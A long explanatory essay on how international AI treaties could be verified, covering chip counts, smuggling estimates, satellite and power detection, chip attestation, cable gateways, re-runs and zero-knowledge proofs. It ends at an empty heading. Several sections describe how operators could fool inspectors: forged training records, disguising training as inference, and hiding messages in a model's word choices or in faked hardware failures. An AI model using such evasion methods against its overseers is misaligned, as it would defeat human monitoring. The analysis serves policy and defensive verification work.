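Proposed AI treaties would cap training at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could enforce a 10^27 cap largely by satellite, but a 10^24 cap would require them to find sites that look like ordinary businesses.

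The number of chips a training run needs depends on the number format and the length of the run. Training on 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed and so halves the number of chips. A slower run needs fewer still, and Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing about 32 megawatts, could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years. But a developer that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI in which the longest run worth starting lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware, algorithms and spending. At today's rates that is about four and a half months. It would reach two years only if an agreement had already slowed progress. A leader seeking a decisive military advantage during a fast race could therefore gain little secrecy by training slowly.

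### Drawing up the account

Compute accounting works like nuclear inspectors' accounting for uranium. The leader declares its inventory, and inspectors compare it with a total they worked out separately. For example, if factories had delivered 10 million chips, of which 6 million went to other countries and 200,000 wore out, the leader should have 3.8 million. If it declared 3.7 million, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000. Those chips would be too few for the 10^27 run in the table but enough for thirty runs of 10^25.

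Outsiders already draw up rough accounts of this kind from public records. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending to estimate each one's share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that it checks its sales estimates against the supply of components, because every chip uses a known amount of processor wafer, packaging and memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this work has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in Chinese hands, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips matched the H100 and one government controlled them all,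 it could carry out three training runs of 10^27 operations at once. That is very unlikely, but the best public account has a margin of error that large.

Inspectors can narrow the margin of error at declared sites by comparing a random sample of serial numbers in the racks with the records. If an owner declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, a check of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only ten are missing, inspectors must check about 2,600 for the same chance. Sampling therefore suits finding large diversions, which are the ones that matter for a decisive advantage.

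Labels can mislead inspectors, however. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the group passed an inspection by presenting dummy servers in place of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works. As a stronger check, they suggest attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key. They also propose that inspectors pick chips at random from a registry and ask the owner to send them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. The burden would be small, since technicians already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, they replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

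People who work on a secret programme may reveal what the records leave out. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest legal protection, rewards and regular interviews with staff. Their model is an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. After Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case about its misuse of customers' money, three people who had exposed the misuse received $83 million. Such rewards work less well against a government that can imprison the informant, although the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when a defector revealed it.

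Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods and sort them by whose help they require. A rival can use satellites, informants, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without the leader's permission, at least in principle. It needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and it needs the chip makers' help to track chips' locations and get automatic reports from the chips.

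### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location tracking works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

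The test sets only a maximum distance between a chip and the server that contacts it. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so a slow reply may come from a nearby chip on a poor connection. The operator needs many servers close to the chips to get useful results. Avellar and Grunewald warn that dishonest owners could interfere with the timing or take over a server. A registry that ties each chip to a particular site would make such cheating harder. Chips in transit or in storage cannot reply.

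Even so, Avellar and Grunewald give the method their highest rating for effectiveness and their lowest for intrusiveness. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing an optional version that will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and it was still under consideration when Avellar and Grunewald described it in September.

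American policymakers want this technology to learn whether exported chips have reached China. A Chinese government worried about the American lead would want to know which chips are in the United States, and it would have little reason to trust servers that Nvidia runs. The two governments would need to run the servers jointly or entrust them to a neutral country, and Chinese engineers would need to examine the software on the chips. Even then, the servers could locate only chips that their owners had connected, so location checks could confirm that declared chips are where the leader says they are but could not find chips it never declared.

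### What satellites have found

Finding undeclared chips means finding the buildings that hold them. The best public test of this is a survey by Epoch AI, whose analysts had no official access. The first version, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, appeared in November 2025 and covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 the survey covered 99 sites and an estimated 46 percent, although Epoch AI says the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent.

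Epoch AI's analysts start with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and use that to estimate its power supply and then its likely number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI's wider checks suggest that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

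Some estimates are badly wrong. Epoch AI's analysts first put the power capacity of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

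An analyst cannot work out a site's compute from its power without knowing which chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment and compute equal to about 81,000 H100s. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts and compute equal to 1,475,000 H100s. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

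The Horinger site also shows how much warning satellites can give. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building was running in June 2025. Two more were running by August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A rival that checked the images every month would see a large increase in the leader's compute coming well before the chips were running, though faster construction would shorten the warning.

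China is better placed than the United States to use these methods, because the United States is ahead in AI and its computing capacity is easier to count. American local governments publish many building and air-quality permits, and American companies announce their projects to investors. Information about Chinese computing is so limited that staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for it as lower bounds.

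### What electricity records could add

Smaller sites may still show up in electricity records. Parshall studied the American grid and asked whether an inspector could find groups of only 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 homes use. Utilities already find loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

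Meter data would rule out homes and most businesses, but Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could still house a 16-chip group. If inspectors visited a random fraction f of these sites and the secret project used k of them, they would miss all k with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need about 131 sites. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 2.3 percent of the 235,000 sites over the two years, or roughly 2,650 a year. By comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

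Larger secret projects are easier for inspectors to catch because they need more sites. If inspectors do not know how large the hidden groups are, Parshall's central estimates are that they would need about 800 visits a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^25. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it, and that nobody generates power off the grid.

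They also assume that the inspectors trust the data. An American agency could trust American utilities, but China would have to accept readings from a grid that its rival controls, and the United States would have to hand over a detailed map of its electricity use. Parshall's method suits a government enforcing an agreement at home, but a foreign government would need its own sensors, or inspectors with the right to choose which sites to visit.

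Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation a known site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, power records could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the declared machine's capacity. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under tight restrictions, which requires far more access than reading a meter.

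### How many chips escape the count

Chip smuggling gives the best evidence of how inaccurate a real count can be. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. It has the chip designer's sales records, customs data and criminal investigators to help enforce the restrictions, yet estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China differ widely.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
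|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, from known cases | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, from chips leaving legal channels | Up to the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales inside China | Up to the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

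The first row comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and the rest from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI started with indictments and news investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then had to guess what share of all smuggling had been detected. The total would be about 375,000 if that share were 80 percent and 3 million if it were 10 percent, before any allowance for false allegations or for chips that never arrived. Epoch AI considered detection rates across that whole range, with a median of 25 percent. As a check, it also estimated the number of dealers in China and how many chips each one sold. The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on what journalists and prosecutors uncovered.

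Trade and procurement records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is a tiny number, but the contracts show who wanted the chips, which a total cannot.

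Chips made in China are harder for foreigners to trace because no American company sells them, but a shortage of components limits how many China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If inspectors could count this memory, they could estimate China's maximum output of AI chips without finding every factory.

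Epoch AI's combined range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, four times the number required for the 10^27 run in the table. Inspectors under an agreement would have better access than Epoch AI's analysts, but they would have to account for chips that nobody had tracked since they left the factory. Counting also gets harder as the stock grows. According to Epoch AI, the compute in newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so an inventory that was accurate in January would be badly out of date by the autumn.

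### Which task fails first

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, ranks verification tasks by how well they would still work if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. It divides the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into three tasks: watching declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips outside the system. Most of the proposals concentrate on declared chips.

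Inspectors can watch declared chips at any scale, because they know where the chips are and can have the power cut off as a last resort. Tracking new chips also stays feasible while so few companies can make them, and governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. Finding hidden chips is the first of the three tasks to become impractical. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. In the test behind this estimate, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, which is a manageable number, but between 10,000 and 30,000 sites exceed 0.1 megawatts.

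Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately conceals it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some thirty times what developers used to train the most powerful models of 2024. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may see more than the public can. The analysis also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty for a worried rival.

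Several imperfect methods together can find more hidden sites than any one of them alone. Suppose satellites would reveal half of all hidden sites of a certain size, power data would reveal half, and informants 40 percent. If the methods failed independently, all three would miss a site only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15 percent of the time. In the bargaining example, a laggard that saw a 50 percent chance of a hidden programme needed inspectors who would catch more than 80 percent, so a combination that caught 85 percent would satisfy it. But the failures would not be independent, because a government that hides a site from satellites will also watch its staff closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, and concludes that inspectors would still struggle to find a well-hidden site with strict security.

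### From chips to capability

Even if the count were accurate, the laggard would still have to work out what the leader could do with its chips, and the answer changes every year. Parshall's formula uses an estimate that better algorithms currently cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 320,000 H100s to train today would take about 36,000 in two years and 4,000 in four. The power needed would fall from 450 megawatts to 50 and then to less than 6. Even without better chips, the training run would drop below 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites are reliable, after about three and a half years.

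Better algorithms make verification harder, but less so if a decisive military advantage comes from being ahead in AI, because the leader has to keep training at the frontier and frontier runs will probably stay large and visible. A fixed skill, such as breaking into a particular kind of command network, takes less computing each year and so becomes easier to acquire in secret, although the defenders also have time to repair their networks. An agreement could lower its limits as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller sites too.

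Developers can also improve a model's answers without a larger training run by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Inspectors who watched only for big training runs would miss this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident about this kind of work.

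A third difficulty is that developers can divide one training run among distant sites, each of which trains its own copy of the model and periodically shares what it has learned. Parshall finds that this often requires little extra computation. It makes satellite searches less effective, because they look for one large building. But it also creates more places that inspectors might visit and involves more technicians, electricians and landlords who might talk. The risk of exposure is greater for a project that must finish within months, because it needs more chips running at once.

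Total compute is a better guide to how much AI a state can run than to what that AI can do. With an accurate chip count, a rival could estimate how many copies of a model the leader could run at once, but not whether the model could disable the rival's early-warning radar.

A chip count also cannot show who is using the chips. Epoch AI estimates the compute that companies own separately from the compute that AI developers use, because developers rent much of their capacity, often under secret contracts (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Armed forces can rent capacity too. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that preventing war might require credible evidence that civilian AI resources are not being put to military use, and that this evidence has to come from checks on the computations themselves.

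## Engineering: checking what chips are used for without exposing secrets

Checking what chips are used for is harder than counting them, because inspectors who looked inside the leader's computers would also see the model weights and training methods that keep it ahead. So engineers have looked for ways to answer a narrow question about a computation while revealing almost nothing else.

In most proposed designs, the operator of the data centre declares what its chips have done, and inspectors check the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this work into four tasks. Mauricio Baker and four colleagues wrote the paper after interviewing 18 experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. Inspectors must establish that the declared jobs ran as described, that they obeyed the agreed rules, that the declared chips did no other work, and that the operator has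 no other chips. Counting chips and searching for sites help only with the last task. Strong methods for three of the tasks achieve little if the fourth is weak, because a cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out an early version of this approach in 2023. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched a declared training run. Later designs also rely on records and sampling, but they differ in what equipment makes the records and how far each side has to trust it.

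### Fingerprints and random checks

The designs use hashes to keep the records secret. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of a file in March and keep the file private. If the inspectors ask about it in June, the operator has to produce a file with the same hash, so it cannot substitute a less incriminating one.

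Inspectors could check a training run as follows:

1. The operator saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's weights, at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between.
2. It sends the inspectors the hashes of these files.
3. The inspectors choose some segments of the run at random.
4. The operator loads the files for those segments into a data centre that both sides trust.
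5. Computers there compare the files with the hashes, repeat each segment and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.

For inference, they would repeat a random sample of users' questions and compare the answers.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable, as it does for chips' serial numbers. If an operator disguises a secret job as ordinary work and 1 percent of its log entries are false as a result, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, since the probability that they all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the length of the log, so 300 are enough for ten thousand entries or ten million. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 3,200 checks to detect a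 false share of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence.

Whether 1 percent is a tolerable error depends on how much computing the log covers. At a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 1 percent of 90 days' work is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far too little for a frontier model. Across ten million chips it is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as a site of 100,000 chips could do in the same time. Inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to catch a secret project of 3 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere among the ten million chips.

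The figure of 300 checks also depends on a re-run always exposing a false entry. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need 600. The log must be complete, because inspectors cannot sample a job that the operator never recorded.

### How an operator could fool a re-run

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because AI chips round off numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small differences, and a cheater can hide changes within that allowance. Cankaya and colleagues report that engineers can now make inference repeat exactly on the same hardware with the same settings. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model with little apparent loss of speed.

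A dishonest operator could also forge a training record that inspectors can reproduce exactly. It might compute the weights elsewhere, hide them in the training data, and write "training" code that copies them out. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, which would disrupt any sequence the operator had arranged. They can also test whether the model fits its most recent training data best, as models normally do. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have tried such defences in only a few experiments and that new attacks may appear. Some kinds of training also generate data as they run, so inspectors can't shuffle it in advance.

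Another trick is to exaggerate how long a legitimate job took. If an operator declares 100 hours for a job that needs 60, the operator gains 40 hours of chip time for something else. Inspectors would have to know how fast the job should run, which is difficult because jobs can run at anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's rated speed.

### The data centre both sides trust

The re-runs need computers that the operator can't rig to fake the results and the inspectors can't use to steal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where neither can see the other's files.

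Very little information has to leave such a site. Three hundred answers of "pass" or "fail" contain at most 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a trillion bytes. Even if the inspectors secretly designed every test to extract one bit of the weights, they would learn almost nothing about the model. Human inspectors who wanted to follow up a strange result would need to see more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate inside the site and then have their memories wiped, but say they do not know when AI will be reliable enough for this.

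The leader would still have to bring its most valuable files into a building that its rival helps to run. One theft could erase much of its lead in models, so it would probably insist on hosting the site on its own territory. The laggard would then worry that the leader could seize or tamper with the computers.

### What a chip can say about itself

Some chips can produce part of the log themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works on Nvidia's current chips. When the system starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key. A remote user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the software they expected. The hardware also encrypts data while the chip processes it, so the owner of the data centre cannot read a customer's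 files. Nvidia calls this combination confidential computing, and Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it.

Inspectors could use the same feature by requiring every chip to load software that records its jobs. The chip would sign a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. It could also count its certificates, so that inspectors could tell if one were missing. Inspectors would get the fullest view of what chips do and wouldn't have to infer it from outside.

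Manufacturers developed confidential computing to stop cloud companies from seeing their customers' data. In treaty verification, the likely cheat is a state that owns the chips, can take them apart and employs some of the world's best engineers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the system's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, also assumes the Nvidia hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. Related products have a poor record even against weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel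 and its competitor AMD.

### Chips that a rival designed

The signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip. If Chinese inspectors checked an American data centre this way, their evidence would depend on Nvidia, an American company that must obey American law. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre. In both cases the designer might have kept copies of the secret keys or added a hidden circuit that lets the chip produce false attestations.

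Inspectors could cancel the manufacturer's keys and take over the right to approve the chips' software. They could also demand the chip's design and compare it with real chips. Engineers do this by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each under an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip, so inspectors could check only a random sample. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to detect tampering between design and factory, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several.

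Hardware mistakes are also expensive to correct, because software updates cannot fix most of them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. For these reasons, many researchers prefer separate monitoring devices. These do not need the fastest circuits, so both sides could build them in an older factory, examine them thoroughly and attach them to existing chips.

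### Taps on the cables

Cankaya and colleagues designed one such device, a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It first removes the places where an operator could hide messages, such as spare fields in data packets and the exact timing between packets. It then hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that declared jobs explain it.

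Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. A second splitter lets the inspectors check whether the operator has altered the hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, it combines contributions from both sides so that neither can control the result.

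The gateway aims to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the data centre, but it cannot prevent the job itself. Results are hardest to stop when they are hidden in the model's ordinary answers. A model often has several almost equally good next words, and an operator can hide a message in the choice among them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a short piece of text) could escape even if inspectors re-ran the model to check its answers. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a trillion-byte model in under three days.

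A military secret may be much smaller than a model. At that rate, a one-megabyte weapon design would leak in a fifth of a second. If engineers made every answer exactly repeatable, the operator could still send signals by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 1,000 bits a day, so the same design would take about 22 years. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a memory stick.

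Nobody had yet built the gateway when Baker and colleagues published the design in June 2026. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal more about the work, but the researchers think the taps would be much harder to build. Those links carry so much data that a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, and Nvidia and other makers would have to change proprietary designs.

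### Recognising training from its power use

A simpler device measures power use. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, and since 2026 researchers have tested how well a monitor can tell them apart.

| Study | Where the readings came from | Result without disguise | Result against disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors built into nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases |
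| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent for the best disguise, at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96 percent of training runs found | At least 87 percent found over a day |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a system that detects training from readings such as power, temperature and memory use, which do not directly reveal the model or its data. The operator's software reports these readings, so a state could fake them unless the chip protected them. The system wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, one round of readings at a site with 100,000 chips and no training would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

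An outside probe avoids the problem of faked readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The best one mixed small adjustments to a model with a great deal of ordinary inference. But the probe needs access to each machine, and it can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar measurements to recover the structure and weights of models and to reconstruct users' text.

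*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter placed further away, where it would detect less. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the method tracks this rhythm even as its speed changes. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but small experiments suggested that training an equally good model would then take 93 to 267 percent more compute. A run that normally takes 32,000 chips would need between 62,000 and 117,000. Other computing work with a regular rhythm could cause false alarms, and nobody has tried the method on a real data centre.

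These methods suit an agreement that limits training, or a site whose owner says it only runs finished models. They would do less to reassure a laggard about a leader that openly trains frontier models, because the laggard already knows about the training and wants to know what it is for.

### Letting a site run models but not train large ones

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of looking for them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups.

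Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes. The group then sends out about one megabyte of text a second. Several groups training one model with a trillion bytes of weights would normally have to exchange about that much data after each step. Over a one-megabyte-per-second link, a single exchange would take about 12 days. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit links this way with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to visit and watch the site but would not need to see any code.

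A single group of chips could still train a small model in 90 days, using up to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers are also finding ways to train with fewer and smaller data exchanges between groups, which would weaken the limit. Chips that can only do inference would be a stronger barrier. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the market for chips specialised for inference has grown since 2024, but a determined state might still be able to train on them. Neither approach would restrict what finished models do, so the leader could run thousands of copies of a military model at a site that complied with every rule.

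### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these methods in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which checks what the chip does. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, including the one that signs its reports. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. Devices in different machines would communicate securely so they could jointly certify a job spread over many chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips and versions that could be added to existing ones.

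The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above an agreed size or pausing it until the model has passed required tests (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes many small security blocks throughout a chip, so that the chip would work only with a valid licence.

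Blocking a forbidden job would reassure a laggard more than reporting it, because the leader may have finished its model by the time a report arrives. But whoever can block a job may also be able to switch off a rival's computers in a crisis. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would publish the whole design and require several parties to approve any change to the rules. That protects the leader only if it can veto changes, and the laggard would want a veto too. The two states may therefore find it easier to agree on a device that records and reports but cannot interfere.

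### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to avoid both special hardware and a shared data centre. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. An operator could use one to prove that an answer came from the model whose hash it had given the inspectors, without showing them the weights. The inspectors would not have to trust the operator's chips, because a chip that ran a different computation could not produce a valid proof.

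The main obstacle is that proofs take a long time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one pass of data through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. The best system for whole passages of text proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a single chip in a large cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second, about 700 times the faster of those rates, though the comparison is rough because the machines and models differ.

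Proofs are getting faster. *Sable* (2026), a newer system, proved a request of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds once its software was ready, but it does not yet have the mode that would keep the inputs secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces a certificate about the outcome of training in 41 to 59 seconds, and an inspector can check it in less than half a second. The system is fast partly because it does not prove each training step separately, and its speed tests used synthetic numbers.

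Even if a proof took no time or computing power to produce, it would cover only the computation that the operator chose to prove, and would not show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors could use proofs to check a random sample of jobs, but they would still need taps, power meters or certificates from the chips to show that the log of jobs was complete.

### Which claims inspectors could check

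The methods suit claims about the size and type of a computation much better than claims about its purpose.

| The leader's claim | Main checks | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| "This site trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP" | Complete log, random re-runs, power readings | Good after several years of work |
| "This site only runs finished models" | Slow links between groups of chips, power meter | Good, except for small training jobs |
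| "This answer came from the model we declared" | Chip certificate, re-run or zero-knowledge proof | Partly possible now |
| "We trained this model only on the declared data" | Re-runs, tests for forged records | Uncertain |
| "This model does not serve weapons design" | Reading what users ask it | Poor |

The claim about weapons design fails because inspectors usually cannot tell a job's purpose from its computation. A model that improves the airflow around a passenger jet performs the same kinds of calculation when an engineer asks about a missile. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could instead restrict training on weapons data, and that inspectors could look for such data in a trusted data centre. They add that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military uses, but their methods cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A design team that used ten chips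 at a site of 100,000 would account for 0.01 percent of the work. Even if 30,000 random checks found that work, inspectors would still have to recognise what the team's questions were for.

Inspectors could have software search the logs for agreed signs of weapons work and report only the number of matches. Engineers could evade the search by splitting a problem into harmless-looking parts or running a copy of the model elsewhere.

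### Military and classified sites

A state that is behind in AI worries most about its rival's armed forces, which are also the users least likely to accept monitors. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may cover it. They recommend more research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to secret locations if inspectors could verify and keep monitoring them. They also advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment, such as a new aircraft, so that inspectors could later visit the computers without seeing it.

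A simpler arrangement would let each state keep a fixed number of chips that nobody inspects. If the leader's allowance were 50,000 H100s, its secret sites could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 90 days. The laggard could then estimate how large a model the leader could train in secret, provided it trusted the count of the leader's other chips. The limit would do little to stop the leader from copying a powerful model from a civilian laboratory and using it for military work, since copying takes almost no computing. It would reduce the number of copies the armed forces could run at once, but a few thousand might be enough for a cyber-attack.

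### How soon inspectors could use these methods

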